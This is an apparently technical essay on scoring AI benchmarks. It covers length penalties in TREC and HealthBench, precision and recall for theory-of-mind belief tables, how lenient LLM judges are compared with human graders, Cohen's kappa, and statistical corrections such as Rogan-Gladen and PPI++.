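A length allowance lets an answer reach a certain length before a penalty begins. TREC, the series of retrieval evaluations behind the nugget method, used one for definition questions in 2003. An answer got 100 characters, not counting spaces, for every vital or okay nugget it contained. Precision was 1 up to that length, and beyond it:

precision = allowance / length

Recall was the share of vital nuggets found, and the final score was F-beta with β = 5, which made the length penalty very mild. For example, an answer with three of five vital nuggets and one okay nugget has an allowance of 400 characters. At 800 characters, its precision drops from 1 to 0.5, but its score falls only from 0.609 to 0.595.

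HealthBench Professional, a set of medical tasks that OpenAI grades with rubrics, has a simpler penalty. As *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives it, with ℓ as the number of characters in the answer:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (ℓ − 2,000)

Each additional 1,000 characters lowers the score by about 2.9 points out of 100. For the related HealthBench Hard, the report uses a penalty of 7.8 points, which reverses a ranking. Without the penalty, KMed-31B would lead GPT-5.6-sol by about 42 to 39, as estimated from the report's rounded answer lengths. With it, GPT-5.6-sol leads 41 to 25, because its answers average about 1,700 characters and KMed-31B's average about 4,100.

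This formula adds points to answers shorter than 2,000 characters. Applied literally, it would raise an empty answer's score on HealthBench Hard from 0 to 15.7, unless another rule prevents this. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical system built from several cooperating models, describes the penalty as applying only to characters beyond 2,000. That version is safer because it never adds points for leaving things out.

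*MDIA* also shows how a length allowance can become a target. It found that answers under 2,000 characters scored worst in its own data, and that above 5,000 characters the penalty outweighed the gains. The developers told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and never exceed 4,000. Average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which by itself reduces the penalty by 4.7 points. If the shorter answers keep the important content, the penalty is working as intended. But scores from before and after such tuning aren't directly comparable.

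In *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), the training reward instead reduces the credit for content, including tables, when the output is much longer or shorter than the reference or repeats itself. It also subtracts points from outputs that exceed an allowed length. It doesn't subtract points from short outputs, because if it did, an empty page could score higher than half a page of correct text.

For belief tables, a limit based on the gold table's length still counts a correct row missing from the gold table the same as an invented one. It works best when set well above the gold table's length, so that it catches only extremely long outputs.

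### Checking extra rows against the story

Only a check against the source can distinguish invented rows from correct rows missing from the gold table. After removing duplicates and matching the rest, the judge would reread the story and decide whether it supports each unmatched row. Checking one table per call would cover all 42,935 unmatched rows and double OmniToM's roughly 8,000 judge calls.

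The scoring rule then decides whether padding pays. Suppose a model has six matched rows and four unsupported ones, and adds ten obvious truths such as "Xiao Hong thinks that Xiao Li is a person." If supported rows count as correct, precision rises from 6/10 to 16/20. If the formula leaves them out, precision stays at 0.60:

precision = matched rows / (matched rows + unsupported rows)

This is the captioning study's formula with an extra step, and it seems the fairest way to treat correct rows that the gold table doesn't list. Recall still depends only on the gold table, so adding obviously true rows doesn't raise recall either.

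The second verdict is the weak point because the judge must decide whether the story supports a belief without a reference answer to compare it with, which is harder than deciding whether two sentences mean the same. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, more than 80% of the errors that strong judges made without a reference answer came from accepting wrong responses. A belief-table judge would have the story, but if it were similarly lenient, invented beliefs would be left out of the precision formula. Researchers could measure this leniency by planting false beliefs among the unmatched rows and counting how many the judge accepts.

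## Agreement with human graders and the size of the scoring error

A lenient judge raises scores even when nobody pads a table. To find out how lenient it is, someone has to match the same rows by hand. Bawatneh and colleagues had people do this for 126 predicted tables, split evenly between Qwen3 32B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral-Large. They then compared five candidate judges with the human decisions:

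| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | People's F1 | Judge's F1 | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% | 0.76 | 58.2 | 64.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 0.69 | 57.7 | 69.3 | 12.6 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 84.4% | 0.69 | 57.7 | 65.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.9% | 0.44 | 57.7 | 75.3 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 74.1% | 0.38 | 57.7 | 67.8 | 24.9 |

Agreement is the share of rows, predicted and gold, for which the judge and the human graders either both found a match or both found none. Each comparison had about 37 rows, so GPT-5 differed from the human graders on four or five. GPT-5's lead over Gemini-2.5 Flash is smaller than the margin of error on GPT-5's figure (±2.9 points), but Llama and DeepSeek are clearly worse.

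### What kappa measures

People found a match for 57.5% of the rows. A judge that accepted every row would therefore agree with them 57.5% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose people accept 58% of the rows, a judge accepts 65%, and they agree on 88%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would accept 0.58 × 0.65 = 37.7% of the rows and both would reject 0.42 × 0.35 = 14.7%. Chance agreement is then 52.4%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) = 0.75. The judge that accepts every row gets a kappa of 0.

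On the usual scale, which *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) also uses, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair". Agreement is substantial for GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, moderate for Llama and fair for DeepSeek. These labels are only conventions. It would be better to compare the scores with how well two people agree on the same task, but Bawatneh and colleagues don't report that for row matching.

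Han and colleagues measured agreement between human graders on a related task. Three experts graded 1,994 answers against reference answers, and their average kappa with each other was 0.80. If matching beliefs were equally hard, GPT-5 would be slightly below human level, but matching beliefs may well be harder.

### Steady leniency and scatter

All five judges gave the tables a higher average F1 than people did, by 6.3 points for GPT-5 and 17.6 for Llama. The mean absolute difference measures how far a judge's scores for individual tables were from the human scores, on average, in either direction. It equals the difference in average F1 if the judge scores every table too high, and is larger if the judge scores some tables too high and others too low.

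Let U be the average amount by which a judge scores tables too high, counting the other tables as zero, and let D be the same for tables it scores too low. Then U − D is the average difference and U + D is the mean absolute difference, which gives:

| Judge | Average difference | Too high (U) | Too low (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +6.3 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | +11.6 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | +8.0 | 10.9 | 2.9 |
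| Llama-3.3 70B | +17.6 | 18.3 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | +10.1 | 17.5 | 7.4 |

DeepSeek is off by twice as much as Gemini-2.5 Flash on individual tables, but its average difference is closer to zero because many of its errors cancel out. Llama's errors are almost all in the same direction, but they may vary in size. The same figures would result if it overrated half the tables by 35 points and graded the rest correctly.

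Averaging over 895 stories removes most of the scatter in the judge's grades but not their leniency, so scatter matters most for the grade of a single story. The published margin of ±0.76 on Gemini-2.5 Pro's score covers only the variation between stories, so it is much narrower than the uncertainty from the judge.

### What the agreement figure leaves out

Agreement depends only on whether a row has a match. If a person matches one of Bob's rows with his belief about the box and the judge matches it with his belief about the safe, they count as agreeing. This measure suits F1, but it doesn't show that the judge can identify which beliefs a model got right.

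High agreement can also hide failures on rare rows. Only 788 of the 22,343 gold rows are false beliefs. A judge that got all of them wrong would lose just 3.5 points of agreement on the gold rows, even though these beliefs are the reason for telling a false-belief story.

A language model judge can do well overall and still do badly on one kind of item. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used language models to check BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is supposed to be acceptable. A panel of three models agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but it found only about one in nine of the pairs that were faulty by the human standard. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) describe a judge that passed their overall test on 485 pairs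 of answers but chose the right answer in only 58 of 154 pairs about following precise instructions.

OmniToM's figure for Llama is also uncertain. Llama's agreement is 75.85% in the comparison of judges but 79.16% in a later table on prompts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 3.3-point gap is about as large as GPT-5's lead over Claude. GPT-5's figure is the same in both places, but it may be slightly too high because the researchers chose both the judge and its prompt using the same 21 stories.

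### Newer judges on simpler matching tasks

The five judges date from 2024 and 2025. Later judges agree with people more closely, but the available comparisons involve simpler decisions than matching two belief tables.

In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), language models judged whether two entries referred to the same entity. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 0.90 between two people. The true answers were known, and the people were right about all the matching pairs but only 82.7% of the non-matching ones. People can be lenient too, so a judge that always agreed with them would repeat their mistakes.

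*Edit Recommendation* (2026) used a judge to decide whether a predicted request would lead to the same edit as the user's actual request. The judge agreed with a person on 93 of 100 pairs, with a kappa of 0.86. It voted three times on each pair, and on the four pairs where its votes split, it agreed with the person on only two. Split votes may therefore be an easy way to find rows that need a human decision.

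Even on difficult material, a language model's agreement with human experts can fall within the range of agreement between the experts themselves. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge's kappa with the combined labels of five experts was 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 on three kinds of decision. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91 across the three.

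Language models still tend to accept too much when they grade. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compared a model judge with two people on individual facts in meeting summaries. In 93 cases the two people agreed with each other but not with the judge, and in 84 of those the judge had accepted a fact they rejected. The judge graded one fact at a time in this check but graded facts in batches for the published scores, so the check may miss errors caused by batching.

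### Changing the judge or the gold tables

Here are the full results of the two regradings by Bawatneh and colleagues, one with Llama-3.3 70B as the judge and one with Mistral-Large's gold tables. They left out models from the same family as the replacement:

| Model | GPT-5 judge, Claude gold tables | Llama judge | Mistral gold tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 61.6 | – | 63.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 58.0 | 74.8 | 63.6 |
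| Mistral-Small 24B | 56.5 | 70.9 | – |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 55.8 | – | 58.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 53.5 | 72.3 | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.6 | 70.4 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 47.1 | – | 52.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.7 | 57.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 37.2 | – | 40.8 |

With Llama as the judge, only the two Mistral models swapped ranks. Mistral-Small went from 2.9 points ahead of Mistral-Large to 1.3 points behind.

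On the 126 hand-graded tables, average F1 was 10.8 points higher with Llama as the judge than with GPT-5. For the same three models in the full benchmark, the gap was 18.1 points. How much more lenient one judge is than another therefore depends on the tables being graded, so it would be unsafe to correct for GPT-5's own leniency by subtracting 6.3 points from every benchmark score.

The new gold tables raised scores by less but swapped the ranks of two pairs of models. Gemma's new lead of 0.4 points over Gemini-2.5 Pro is within the margin of error. In the other swap, Qwen3 32B went from 4.1 points behind Gemini-2.5 Flash to 0.7 ahead.

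Models that write few rows mostly gained more than those that write many, with Gemini-2.5 Pro as the main exception. This could be because Mistral's gold tables are shorter than Claude's, though the paper doesn't give their length, or because the two models divide beliefs into rows differently. Either way, some of the difference between Qwen and Flash depends on which model wrote the gold tables.

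### Prompt detail and reasoning effort

More detailed judge prompts slightly improved agreement with human graders. GPT-5's agreement rose from 85.1% with the shortest prompt to 87.8% with the longest, and nearly all of the gain came from the first increase in detail. Llama's rose from 74.3% to 79.2%, though the latter is the higher of two conflicting figures.

More reasoning made almost no difference for GPT-5 (87.76% at low effort, 87.89% at medium) or Gemini-2.5 Flash (85.80% without thinking, 85.44% with it). *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found the same for a newer judge, GLM-5.3, which was right 96.7% of the time at its default effort and 96.6% at low effort on a task about classifying accuracy. Of the 59 errors GLM-5.3 made at default effort, 56 were on items classed as ambiguous in the benchmark.

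The same study shows why agreement alone is a poor guide to choosing a prompt. Adding a long set of examples barely changed the judges' accuracy (from 96.6% to 96.0%) but reduced the share of their errors that were too lenient from 81% to 52%. The examples in OmniToM's judge prompt could have had a similar effect on leniency without noticeably changing agreement.

Voting is also unlikely to remove an error that the votes share. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), five votes by the small model Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because its mistakes were correlated. All five of OmniToM's candidate judges score tables too high on average, so a panel of them would probably do the same.

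### Belief traces from team dialogues

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* used six recorded dialogues in which a searcher walks through a building while a director with a partly wrong map gives directions over an audio link. After each of the 1,142 utterances, a model updated a running record, called a trace, of each person's beliefs, goals and commitments.

The models were o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 8.5B, and they saw only the transcript. People also wrote traces from the transcript alone. The ground truth came from people who could watch video from the searcher's head camera. A judge then compared each trace with the ground truth and listed four types of discrepancy:

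| Type | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Omission | The trace lacks a belief or goal that is in the ground truth |
| Unsupported belief | The trace has a belief that the ground truth neither confirms nor contradicts |
| False belief | The trace has a wrong belief, such as a green box in room 3 when the box there is pink |
| Belief contradiction | The searcher and the director hold opposite beliefs about the same thing |

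In a belief table, omissions lower recall, while unsupported and false beliefs lower precision. A contradiction, as defined here, is not always an error. Alice and Bob hold opposite beliefs about where the object is, so a correct table must include both.

For one of the six dialogues, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked by hand whether the flagged discrepancies were real:

| Who wrote the trace | Judge | Flagged | Correct |
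|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 177 | 155 (88%) |
| Gemma 8.5B | Gemma 8.5B | 186 | 147 (79%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 (73%) |
| People | Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 98 (52%) |

Before this check, the people's trace had about as many discrepancies as Gemma's. Without the false alarms, it had 98 and Gemma's had 147. Almost half the discrepancies flagged in the people's trace were false alarms, so the raw counts made people look worse than they were.

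Nobody measured how many discrepancies the judges missed. This is a serious gap because each model judged its own trace, and a model that misunderstood a remark while writing the trace may misunderstand it again while checking. Gemma flagged only one omission across all six dialogues, while o3-mini flagged 55 in the first dialogue alone. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz attribute this difference to how the models write traces, but it could equally mean that Gemma is bad at noticing omissions. Settling the question would require a different judge for both models' traces.

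Some of the printed totals are also wrong. For the checked dialogue, the paper gives 204 discrepancies for o3-mini, 530 for Claude and 188 for people, but the counts for the four types add up to 177, 528 and 187. These sums match the hand check. The published overall score for o3-mini also follows from 177 rather than 204, so the mistake seems confined to the printed total.

### Strict and generous alignment

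Checking a judge's complaints by hand is slow, so researchers sometimes use another program to compare them with errors that people have already marked. The rule for matching complaints to errors can change the conclusion.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested whether a judge finds more errors in an answer when it also sees the source text. The three researchers work at a company, Hosho. They used two rules to decide whether a complaint pointed to a marked error. The strict rule required the complaint to quote text that overlapped with the error. The generous rule let a small language model decide whether the complaint identified the error:

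| Alignment rule | Errors found without the source | Errors found with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65% | 91% |
| Strict | 95% | 92% |

Giving the judge the source helps a great deal under the generous rule but makes no clear difference under the strict one. The two rules gave the same verdict for 94% of the errors when the judge had the source, but for only 70% when it didn't.

The "strict" rule checks for overlapping wording without checking that the meaning matches. When the judge did not have the source, it quoted large parts of the answer, and these quotations overlapped with the errors even when the complaint was about something else. Long statements score well on word overlap for the same reason. The generous result seems more believable here, and Kumar and colleagues also base their main claims on results that need no alignment step.

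The generous rule was tested in two ways. First, complaints were paired with marked errors from unrelated texts, and the matcher accepted only 3 of 598 pairs. Then Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated the matching. On the data in the table above, it agreed with the original matcher on 92% of decisions without the source and 96% with it. Kappa was 0.83 without the source but only 0.77 with it, because two matchers will often agree by chance when nine out of ten errors are matched.

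On a set of news summaries, the second matcher was much stricter than the first. Without the source, it credited the judge with finding 75% of the errors, compared with the first matcher's 96%. With the source, the figures were 72% and 91%. Both results fell by about 20 points, so the comparison between the two conditions barely changed. No person checked the matchers' decisions.

The test with unrelated texts would be easy to adapt to belief tables. Researchers could pair a predicted table with the gold table of another story and count the matches, nearly all of which would be false. They would first have to rename the characters so that the names match, or the rule against matching beliefs across actors would make the test too easy. The test would still catch only a judge's obvious errors, since a lenient judge is most likely to wrongly match two similar beliefs from the same story.

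### Correcting a matched share

If hand-graded rows show how often a judge errs, a formula can correct its results. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges.

Let t be the true share of rows that have a match. Let f be the false-match rate, meaning the chance that the judge accepts a row that has no match, and let m be the missed-match rate, the chance that it rejects a row that has one. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share s that the judge accepts comes from two sources, real matches it recognizes and false ones it lets through:

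s = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (s − f) / (1 − f − m)

Suppose the judge accepts 65% of a model's predicted rows, with a false-match rate of 20% and a missed-match rate of 5%. The corrected precision is (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.60.

A judge with these error rates inflates the scores of weak models most. A model with a true precision of 0.40 would get 0.50, while one with 0.80 would still get 0.80, because at that level the false matches and missed matches cancel out. Above 0.80, the judge's scores would be too low. Differences between models therefore look smaller than they are.

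The error rates are themselves estimates, which adds uncertainty. If people have graded n₀ rows without a match and n₁ rows with one, and the judge has graded a very large number of rows, the 95% margin is roughly:

1.96 × √( (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ + t² × m(1 − m)/n₁ ) / (1 − f − m)

With 100 hand-graded rows of each kind, the margin in the example is about ±0.05. The 4,715 rows that people graded for OmniToM would give a much smaller margin, though not as small as the formula implies, because rows from the same story are not independent.

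Bawatneh and colleagues don't publish the two error rates, and they can't be calculated from the agreement figure. If 58% of rows truly have a match and the judge is wrong about 12% of all rows, it could accept anywhere from 46% of rows, if every error is a missed match, to 70%, if every error is a false match. Publishing four counts would be enough: the rows matched by both the judge and the people, by neither, by only the judge, and by only the people.

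To correct F1, one would correct precision and recall separately, since the judge may make different mistakes on predicted and gold rows. This works for totals over many stories but can fail for a single story. With the error rates above, a judged precision of 0.15 would be corrected to −0.07. OmniToM averages F1 over stories, so the correction doesn't apply directly to its published scores.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) stresses that the error rates must also describe the same kind of decision as the share being corrected. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs of review comments and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-match rate of 3%. A typical OmniToM story has about 350 possible pairs of rows. If only 14 of them truly match, this judge would find about 12 real matches and add about 11 false ones, so the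 false-match rate per row would be far higher than 3%.

*Catching One in Five* also describes a case the formula can't handle, in which a judge reported no problems in a batch of conversations. Similarly, if a judge matches none of a model's third-order beliefs, the corrected share is zero or less, however many matches the judge missed. Only human grading can then show how many matches there are.

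### When error rates differ between models

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the tested tables are better or worse than the hand-graded ones, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. If those rates differ between models, using a single correction can make a comparison worse.

Here is an invented example with two models. The missed-match rate is 5% for both, but the judge accepts false matches more readily for model B, perhaps because B writes long rows that resemble several gold rows:

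| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| False-match rate | 10% | 30% |
| Precision according to the judge | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Corrected with a shared rate of 20% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Corrected with each model's own rate | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Model A's true lead is five points. The judge's scores put it about four points behind, and the shared correction widens the deficit to five, because dividing by 0.75 enlarges any error that the shared rate doesn't remove. A weaker judge makes the divisor smaller and this effect larger.

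Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind in practice. Two judges graded the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions. Fiedler measured judge quality as 1 − f − m, the divisor in the formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses:

| Subject and judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
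| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers, so any preference the Gemma judge has for its own model family can't be the whole explanation. Using a shared correction in biology made the better model look worse, and this wrong result appeared reliable.

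Belief tables show signs of the same problem. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama as the judge raised Mistral-Large's score by 18.7 points and Mistral-Small's by 14.5, so at least one judge's scoring error must differ between the two models. In the dialogue study, Claude's complaints were right 73% of the time about its own trace and 52% of the time about the people's. OmniToM's hand-graded tables come from three of the nine ranked models, so they could provide separate error rates for only those three.

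A safer method, called PPI++, uses some hand-graded output from every model in the comparison. In its simplest form, it adjusts the human result on the sample by the change in the judge's result between the sample and the full set:

estimate = people's score on the sample + (judge's score on everything − judge's score on the sample)

If human graders give a sample of a model's outputs an F1 of 50, and the judge gives that sample 57 and the full set 59, the estimate is 50 + (59 − 57) = 52. The full version, PPI++, multiplies the difference in parentheses by a weight chosen to reduce random error. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed fairly accurate when the judge's error rates differed between models. It also works with any average, including the average F1 per story.

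The drawback is the amount of human grading. Hand-grading 40 tables for each of the nine models would mean 360 tables, almost three times as many as Bawatneh and colleagues had people grade. Given how much GPT-5's scores for individual tables differ from people's, that would still leave a margin of error of roughly ±3 points, which is wider than the gaps between neighboring models from second to sixth place.
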